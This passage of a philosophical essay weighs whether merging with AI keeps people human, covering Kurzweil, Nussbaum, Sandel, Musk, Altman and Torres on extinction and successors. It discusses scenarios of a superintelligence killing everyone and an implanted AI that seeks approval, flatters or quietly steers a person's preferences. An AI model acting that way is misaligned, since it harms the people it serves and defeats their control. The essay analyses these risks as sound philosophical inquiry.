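If overcoming limits is enough to make something human, some software is already human. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves its own code, is a very clear example of overcoming one's limits. By the same standard, an alien civilisation that invented spaceships would also be human.

Kurzweil excludes the aliens by adding a condition about origins. He says that artificial intelligence should count as human because it comes entirely from our civilisation and draws at least partly on the design of the human brain. He made a similar point to Fortune about machines that use language, saying that they "did not come from Mars", that we created them, and that they are a way of expanding who we are.

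Kurzweil's argument from the brain's design is weaker than he expected in 2005, since engineers built today's language models without first working out how the brain works. He could rely more on the fact that these models learn from what people have written. But coming from people isn't enough to make something human, since cheese and motorways come from people too. Some things people make are extensions of their makers, as a pen is when someone uses it to do long multiplication, and others are simply products. A machine that has its own aims and that nobody is using to think with looks more like a product.

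Kurzweil's definition has its strangest result if the argument for extinction is sound. Suppose a superintelligence built by an American company kills everyone, then spreads across the galaxy and keeps improving itself. It comes from human civilisation and never stops going beyond its limits, so by Kurzweil's criteria it would be human. Humanity would then be thriving, even though our species would have gone terminally extinct in Torres's terms. Whether or not such a successor would have any value, the definition doesn't reassure people who are worried about being killed, because it would count humanity as surviving even if everyone alive were murdered.

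Kurzweil would object that he doesn't expect this. He thinks advanced AI will be so closely embedded in our bodies and brains that it will reflect our values "because it will be us". He could add to the definition that humanity continues only if living people become part of what comes next. That would rightly exclude the murderous machine, but only by requiring particular people and their values to carry on. A machine in which they did might count as a continuation of humanity even if it never overcame another limit.

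### Nussbaum and the offer Odysseus refused

In "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks why Odysseus's choice to remain mortal makes sense to us. The goddess Calypso offers to make him immortal and ageless if he will stay with her. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than a goddess and will grow old, but he chooses to go home to her.

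She answers that much of what we value depends on our limits. The Greek gods can't show much courage, because they can't die. A footrace would have little point among beings who could instantly be anywhere they liked. Love between people who need each other and could lose each other is different from love between beings without that need or risk.

Nussbaum distinguishes two kinds of transcendence. In the first, people go beyond their ordinary selves within a human life, by becoming braver, more perceptive or less selfish, or by writing a great novel. She doesn't conclude that people should accept themselves as they are, and she thinks there is enough of this first kind to keep anyone busy. In the second, people try to leave the basic conditions of human life behind and live as another sort of being. She thinks this wish is incoherent if we imagine that the other life would be better for us.

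The distinction accounts for most of Kurzweil's favourite examples without supporting his conclusion. Flight and medicine help people do more within a human life. Odysseus, who is famous for getting around obstacles and leaves Calypso's island on a raft he built, is as good an example as any of a human who goes beyond limits. Yet he turns down Calypso's offer of immortality, which would have freed him from the largest limit, death.

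A transhumanist can answer that Calypso is a poor model for a posthuman. Greek gods have hardly any limits, but posthumans would still have finite time and energy, could still lose one another, and would still face problems that were hard even for them. New limits would make new kinds of courage and achievement possible, just as the piano made possible a kind of excellence that no one in Homer's world could have wanted.

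That is a good reply to anyone who thinks posthuman lives would be empty, but it is less effective against Nussbaum's claim about what would be better for us. A life can be excellent for the being that lives it and still not be an improvement on mine, if becoming that being would mean giving up most of what I care about. But Nussbaum still needs to explain which conditions are basic. Mortality is on her list, yet life has become much longer without making courage impossible, and it isn't obvious how long life would have to be before it did.

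### Sandel and the gifts we did not earn

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the wish to overcome limits rather than to the results. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he defends what he calls the giftedness of life, the recognition that our talents are not wholly our own doing, even when we have worked hard to develop them. He worries that enhancement expresses a drive to master everything about ourselves, and that people who gave in to that drive would forget how much they owe to luck.

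Sandel thinks this would affect how people treat one another. People who don't know whether they will fall ill have a reason to share the cost of illness through insurance. If the healthy could be certain of staying healthy, they would leave the scheme. Similarly, successful people who see their talents as good fortune have a reason to share what they earn with people who were less lucky. Those who had bought their talents might think they deserved everything they got. He also thinks parenthood teaches people to accept what they didn't choose, and that they would learn this less well if they designed their children. He doesn't object to medicine, because he thinks healing restores human capacities rather than overriding them.

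More had already written something like an answer in "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999). He thanks nature for what she has made us, tells her that she has in many ways done a poor job, and proposes amendments to the human constitution. The letter is playful, but it seriously suggests that people can be grateful for what they were given and still improve it, as they might add a room to an inherited house. The ability to go beyond limits is itself a gift in Sandel's sense, since nobody earned it.

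Luck wouldn't disappear either. A woman who bought a perfect memory would owe it to being born at the right time, having the money, and the work of thousands of engineers she had never met. She would have as much reason as anyone to help people who had been less fortunate. Sandel can fairly respond that she might not see it that way, as many rich people don't now. That prediction about how enhancement would affect people's attitudes could well be right, but ingratitude wouldn't make her any less human. Sandel's argument gives her a reason to be careful about why she wants the implant and what she does with it, but it doesn't count against Kurzweil's claim that she would remain human.

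### Hauskeller on appeals to human nature

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller criticises the reply for appealing to human nature at all. In "Prometheus Unbound" (2009), he points out that transhumanists usually reject such appeals. When Kass says that we should respect the nature we have been given, they answer that what is natural needn't be good. Yet they also say that it is human nature to go beyond human nature, and offer this as a reason to do so.

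Kurzweil often writes as though our nature gave us a task. "I think the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he told Fortune. But the traits a species has evolved don't give it a purpose. People characteristically favour their own group and fight wars, and no one concludes that they should do more of either. They also tend to want their homes and habits to stay as they are. If the urge to go beyond limits were an argument for merging with machines, this wish would be an argument against it. Anyone who picks one of these tendencies as our true nature has already decided that it is the good one.

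The transhumanist's best response is to stop citing human nature as a reason to merge with machines, but to keep defending merging against the charge that it would make us less human. Whether merging with a machine would be good for a woman depends on what her life would be like afterwards, and human nature doesn't settle that. But if a critic tells her that she will lose her humanity because she will have changed, she can reply that humans have always changed themselves, and that writing and vaccination altered people without making them any less human. This reply relies only on historical fact, which is hardly in dispute, and doesn't require her to claim that going beyond limits is the essence or purpose of humanity.

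Used in this way, Kurzweil's reply succeeds. Change alone isn't evidence of lost humanity, so a critic has to say specifically what a person would lose by going beyond human limits and why it matters. Nussbaum and Agar try to do this by pointing to kinds of love and achievement that depend on our being roughly as limited as we are. Bill, in Kurzweil's dialogue, says only that past a certain point we lose "some ineffable quality that gives life meaning". Unless he can say more about what that quality is, the fact that a person has changed gives him no reason to think she has lost it.

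## Whether merging would protect humanity or end it by another route

Kurzweil would want people to merge with machines even if machines posed no danger. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given a more urgent reason to merge. They say superintelligence is coming and people who don't join with it may lose control of their future. If they are right, someone might sensibly accept an operation they would otherwise refuse, even one that risked their life or their humanity.

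### Musk's and Altman's arguments

In Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The control problem is that machines much more intelligent than us may not do what we want, and the usefulness problem is that we may have nothing left to contribute.

He gave a longer version in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which came out two months later. In 2015 he had said that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI, but he had since concluded that nobody would stop. His argument runs roughly like this:

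1. AI will far surpass human intelligence.
2. The more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
3. How separate it is depends mainly on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and computer.
4. So people should build much faster links to the brain before AI gets too far ahead.

Musk complained that people now talk to computers by slowly moving two thumbs over a phone. Unless people merge with machines, he expects them to end up useless or like house cats, and he said a house cat would be a good outcome. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports a grimmer comparison, to the gorillas and chimpanzees that humans have pushed into small corners of the world.

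In his 2017 post, Altman argued for merging as a way to avoid conflict rather than to increase bandwidth. He said that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, and that merging would put everyone on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a larger one.

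Kahn writes that Musk and Altman see merging as our only hope of controlling superintelligence, but their own words are a little more cautious. Musk said "maybe", and Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario". Both also have a financial stake in merging. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reports that Altman's interface company was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched.

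### Whether the interfaces can arrive in time

Musk's plan works only if brain interfaces arrive in time. He told Wait But Why that he didn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of them, and that he had passed over genetic engineering because a human takes twenty years to grow up. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be able to use an interface in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. By November 2026, only people with severe disabilities had received Neuralink's device.

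Kurzweil's schedule has a similar problem. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 we will be able to connect our brains directly to it. People might therefore live for up to fifteen years alongside a superintelligence they hadn't fully joined. Kurzweil expects the change to be gradual, and writes that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". But in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point where "we no longer have control of AI". This seems to conflict with the idea that merging would keep us in control, since the merger is supposed to be complete by then.

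In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubts that brain-computer interfaces would help much even if surgeons could install them soon. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and in one study Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants had worse verbal fluency and verbal memory than patients without them. A healthy person would want a large benefit to justify such risks, and Bostrom thinks she could get most of the benefits from a computer outside her body. Her retina can already send her brain nearly 10 million bits per second. She is limited by how fast her brain can make sense of the information, and speeding that up would mean upgrading nearly the whole brain. But an artificial system that could do nearly all of a brain's work would already be human-level AI, and it wouldn't need to be inside a person.

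Musk could answer that he is mainly worried about output, which is far slower than input, but output may be slow because thinking is. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that human behaviour conveys only about ten bits per second. Someone typing 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second, and each carries roughly one bit because English is predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in memory contests and blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, so they place the limit in the brain rather than the fingers. An implant might still pick up more than people normally express, such as half-formed thoughts, but they might not want a machine to act on those.

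Musk's interviewer raised the related worry that a computer would still think far faster than the person connected to it. Musk replied that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct". A faster connection wouldn't speed up the person's own thinking. If the machine thought a million times faster, it could do more than eleven days' worth of human thinking while the person spent one second on a decision.

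Merging might still help for a while. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. But chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If the same happens in other kinds of thinking, a human and a machine together may do better than the machine alone for only a short period.

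### Whether joining a machine would change its aims

Even if the interfaces arrive in time, Musk's argument depends on his claim that an AI is less likely to turn on people if it is less separate from them. This is doubtful as a general rule. If surgeons connected a woman's brain to a superintelligence that cared only about calculating digits of pi, the AI would gain access to her brain but wouldn't start to care about her. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, makes a similar objection to Altman, who assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

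A close connection between a person and a machine also lets the machine influence the person. Wait But Why, which is mostly enthusiastic about interfaces, warns that a hacker might use one to change your vote or your identity without your knowing. A misaligned AI that was already part of the system could do the same without having to break in.

Merging might offer some protection, because an AI's aims may depend on how it develops. Defenders of merging can say that the added part would start with no aims of its own, develop alongside a person, and learn what she wanted from the inside. This possibility is overlooked by the objection that merging is unnecessary if an AI's aims are good and makes things worse if they are bad. Musk compares the added part to the cortex, which does most of our reasoning, and the limbic system, which is involved in hunger and fear. People think of hunger as their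 own rather than their limbic system's, and he expects that a person would likewise feel that she had solved a problem when the artificial part solved it.

The best argument for merging as protection is that a system growing up with a person would have far more information about what she cared about than a chatbot gets from customers' ratings. This might work to some extent. But growing up with her is still a kind of training, and the system might learn to win her approval instead of doing what she wanted. Unlike a chatbot, which can only flatter its users, it might also be able to change what she liked.

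She might not notice, either. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People usually missed the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they hadn't picked. So the added part could feel completely like her own even if it was steering her.

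Altman's examples don't help his case. He thinks the merge has already begun because he sees phones directing what we do and social media determining how we feel. He admits that he finds the algorithms behind them very hard to resist, and that he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be. Their creators set the goals these algorithms are built to meet, so if using them is an early form of merging, it has given other people more power over us.

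### Who would govern the joined mind

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that merging will give us "millions of times" the computing power that biology did. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports him as saying that we will be a million times smarter by around 2045. If a woman's total computing power were a million times what her brain has now, and her brain were unchanged, its share of the total would be

1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001 per cent

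For every year of thinking that the joined mind did, her brain would contribute about 32 seconds.

Her brain could still have more than a millionth of the control. Someone who owns a company with a million employees does a tiny share of its work but can decide what it makes. Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests the same thing, since much of the time we use the cleverer cortex to get the food and company that older parts of the brain make us want.

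But owners keep control of companies because courts enforce their rights and because they can replace employees who disobey. The cortex can't survive without the body that the older parts of the brain help run, yet it sometimes overrules them, as when people go on hunger strike. The artificial part of the joined mind might be able to run without the woman. Her brain would govern it only as long as the AI kept treating her wishes as decisive, and making an AI do that reliably is the alignment problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

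Kurzweil would reject the question of which part governs. He says in the same TWiT report that it won't be "us versus AI". The slides for a talk called *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* describe the artificial part overtaking and then dwarfing the biological part, and include the line "it's all still you". On this view the woman is both the brain and the machine, not a small brain trying to control a large machine.

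She might be, if she can survive so large a change. But what she wants would then depend almost entirely on the part that does almost all the thinking. If its aims drifted, she would still be in control of herself in a sense, but nobody would be looking after what she merged to protect. According to the slides, the market and the risk from AI will also push people from a mixture of biology and silicon to silicon alone. That seems plausible, because a mind that has to wait for a slow brain would lose to one that doesn't. In that case, merging would only delay the replacement of human brains.

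Musk also proposes spreading the power widely as a safeguard, with billions of people, each joined to an AI, deciding the future together. If only one person were Superman, he could rule everyone else, but if everyone were, they could keep one another in check. This works if defending is about as easy as attacking. If defending is much harder, spreading the power makes the danger worse, because if even one in a billion people wanted to release a deadly disease, there would be eight such people in a population of eight billion superhumans.

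In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) doubts that the power would be spread so widely. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and predicts that the billionaires who control the technology will never let the masses join them. That prediction is probably too strong, since companies usually earn more by selling to everyone, as they did with phones. But people who merged first might soon be so far ahead that they no longer needed customers. Musk's safeguard therefore requires nearly everyone to merge at nearly the same time.

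Some defenders of merging make a more modest case. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without some fusion of man and machine. Musk likewise asked why anyone would go in another direction. One answer is that merging is safe only if the AI has good aims, so it makes sense to work on those first. Interfaces look more promising as a way to keep people useful. A woman with a much better memory could do more and check more of what AI systems did, without handing nearly all her thinking over to one.

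### Terminal and final extinction

Even if everyone merged and nobody lost control, whether humanity had survived would depend on what we mean by extinction. Torres calls extinction terminal if our species disappears forever, and final if it also leaves no successors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, adds normative extinction, in which our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

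Applied to four possible outcomes, the terms give these results:

| Outcome | Terminal extinction | Final extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is killed and nothing succeeds us | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone is killed and machines replace us | Yes | No |
| Everyone willingly uploads and no biological humans remain | Yes | No |
| Some people merge and others live on unaltered | No | No |

The second outcome could turn into the first. If machines killed us before they could maintain their own power stations, they would soon stop working and leave no successors.

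The table classifies both a massacre and a voluntary migration as terminal but not final, although almost everyone would think the massacre far worse. The terms describe what is left at the end, but not whether anyone died unwillingly, whether the uploads are conscious, or whether they are the same people who were uploaded. If uploading produced unconscious copies, the third outcome would be an unrecognised mass suicide and would also count as normative extinction.

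Torres uses these distinctions to criticise people who warn about AI. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres argues that some notable signatories don't mind terminal extinction and want to avoid only the other two kinds. This argument has some basis. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants with moral status comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. If such descendants survived, our species could disappear without this counting as human extinction.

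However, someone can accept that our species may one day be succeeded and still be horrified at the thought of a machine killing eight billion people. Torres is right that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite futures, but they may agree fully about the immediate danger. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the term, points out that what we think we should preserve often depends on what we take humanity to be, which in turn depends on what we value about humans. We can't use the table to decide what to value or preserve.

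### People who would welcome successors

Hans Moravec expected machines to replace us. In a passage Torres quotes, he "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". He was cheerful because he saw the machines as our "mind children", which would inherit our culture instead of our genes.

Parents are glad that their children will outlive them, but they would die anyway, and their children don't normally kill them. The comparison therefore supports Moravec's attitude much better if people die out slowly, or become machines themselves, than if machines kill everyone.

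Torres reports an argument by the philosopher Derek Shiller, which Shiller calls speculative, that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. The argument requires these creatures to be conscious, since otherwise their lives wouldn't be good or bad for them.

The British philosopher Nick Land doesn't require that our successors resemble us or be happy. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He sees capitalism and technology as a single process that makes intelligence grow, with people as temporary parts. He rejects Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, because he expects minds that aim at becoming more intelligent to beat those that aim at anything else. Even if he is right about which minds would win, it doesn't follow that we should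 be pleased, since a disease can also win by spreading faster than its rivals.

The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, mainly predicts successors and questions our reasons for fearing them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains. Ordinary humans mostly live in retirement on their investments, and most of the ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people. If he is right, human minds would survive uploading, but very few people's minds would flourish, which gives some support to Torres's worry about who gets to merge.

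In later essays, Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of change. Our biological descendants would eventually have values that we found strange or repellent, just as our values would have appalled many of our ancestors. He asks why artificial descendants with strange values should be so much worse. This is a good challenge to people who object only to the successors' values, but it doesn't answer those who object to being killed, because descendants have generally not killed their ancestors.

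### People who would not

Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to our own species in "The Human Prejudice", also questioned whether it could mean anything to say that the universe would be better without us. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which human life could be important or unimportant, and that its importance to us was enough. If he is right, we have no reason to favor digital life on the grounds that it is the next step in cosmic evolution, as Google's co-founder Larry Page has argued, because the cosmos has no goals.

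Shiller can reply that he means the new lives would be better for the creatures living them, not better from the point of view of the universe. But parents wouldn't exchange their baby for a happier one, and few of us think they should. Williams can say that we are entitled to a similar attachment to human beings, even if other beings would enjoy living on Earth more.

Torres objects to extinction for a different reason, holding that it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in bringing it about. If everyone freely uploaded and nobody suffered or died, Torres could not call the result bad just because our species had gone. Torres does warn that uploads would share memories at the click of a button until everyone melted into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind", a new species of "digital posthumans". This is possible, but being able to share memories wouldn't force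 uploads to do so, and the Hogan twins seem to have remained two people despite sharing sensations. Torres's strongest objections to merging are therefore about who would own it, who would be left out and whether it would kill people.

### What divides them

In the most attractive version of the third outcome, everyone freely agrees to upload, and the uploads are conscious, remember their old lives and still love the same people. Moravec would be delighted, and Torres would have little to object to. Someone with Williams's kind of loyalty might still have a reason to regret it, but much of what she was loyal to would still be there.

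If people had not consented to the transition, Torres would object strongly, and so would most people who otherwise like the idea of successors. Getting everyone's consent is harder than it sounds. If 99.9 per cent of people agreed to upload, about eight million would not have agreed, and anyone who wanted the whole species to upload would have to wait for them to die or force them.

If the successors were machines that inherited nothing from us, there would be no continuity, and Moravec would lose his reason to see them as children. Land would be content, and Shiller might be too if the machines were happy. If the machines were not conscious, Shiller would have no reason to want them, but Land might not mind, since he admires intelligence.

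People could check for consent by asking one another, but consciousness is much harder to check because an upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was. This is a reason to prefer the fourth outcome, in which some people merge and others don't. There would still be human beings if merging turned out to have killed everyone who tried it, and the others could join later if it turned out well.

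But people who didn't merge would live alongside minds far more powerful than their own, some of which had once been human. Torres suggests that posthumans might keep them in pens, like sheep, or at home, like dogs. Musk thought that being a house cat was a good outcome, but a cat has no say in whether its owner keeps it. Unaltered people would need land, energy and laws that the merged couldn't repeal, just as they would if the superintelligence had never been human.
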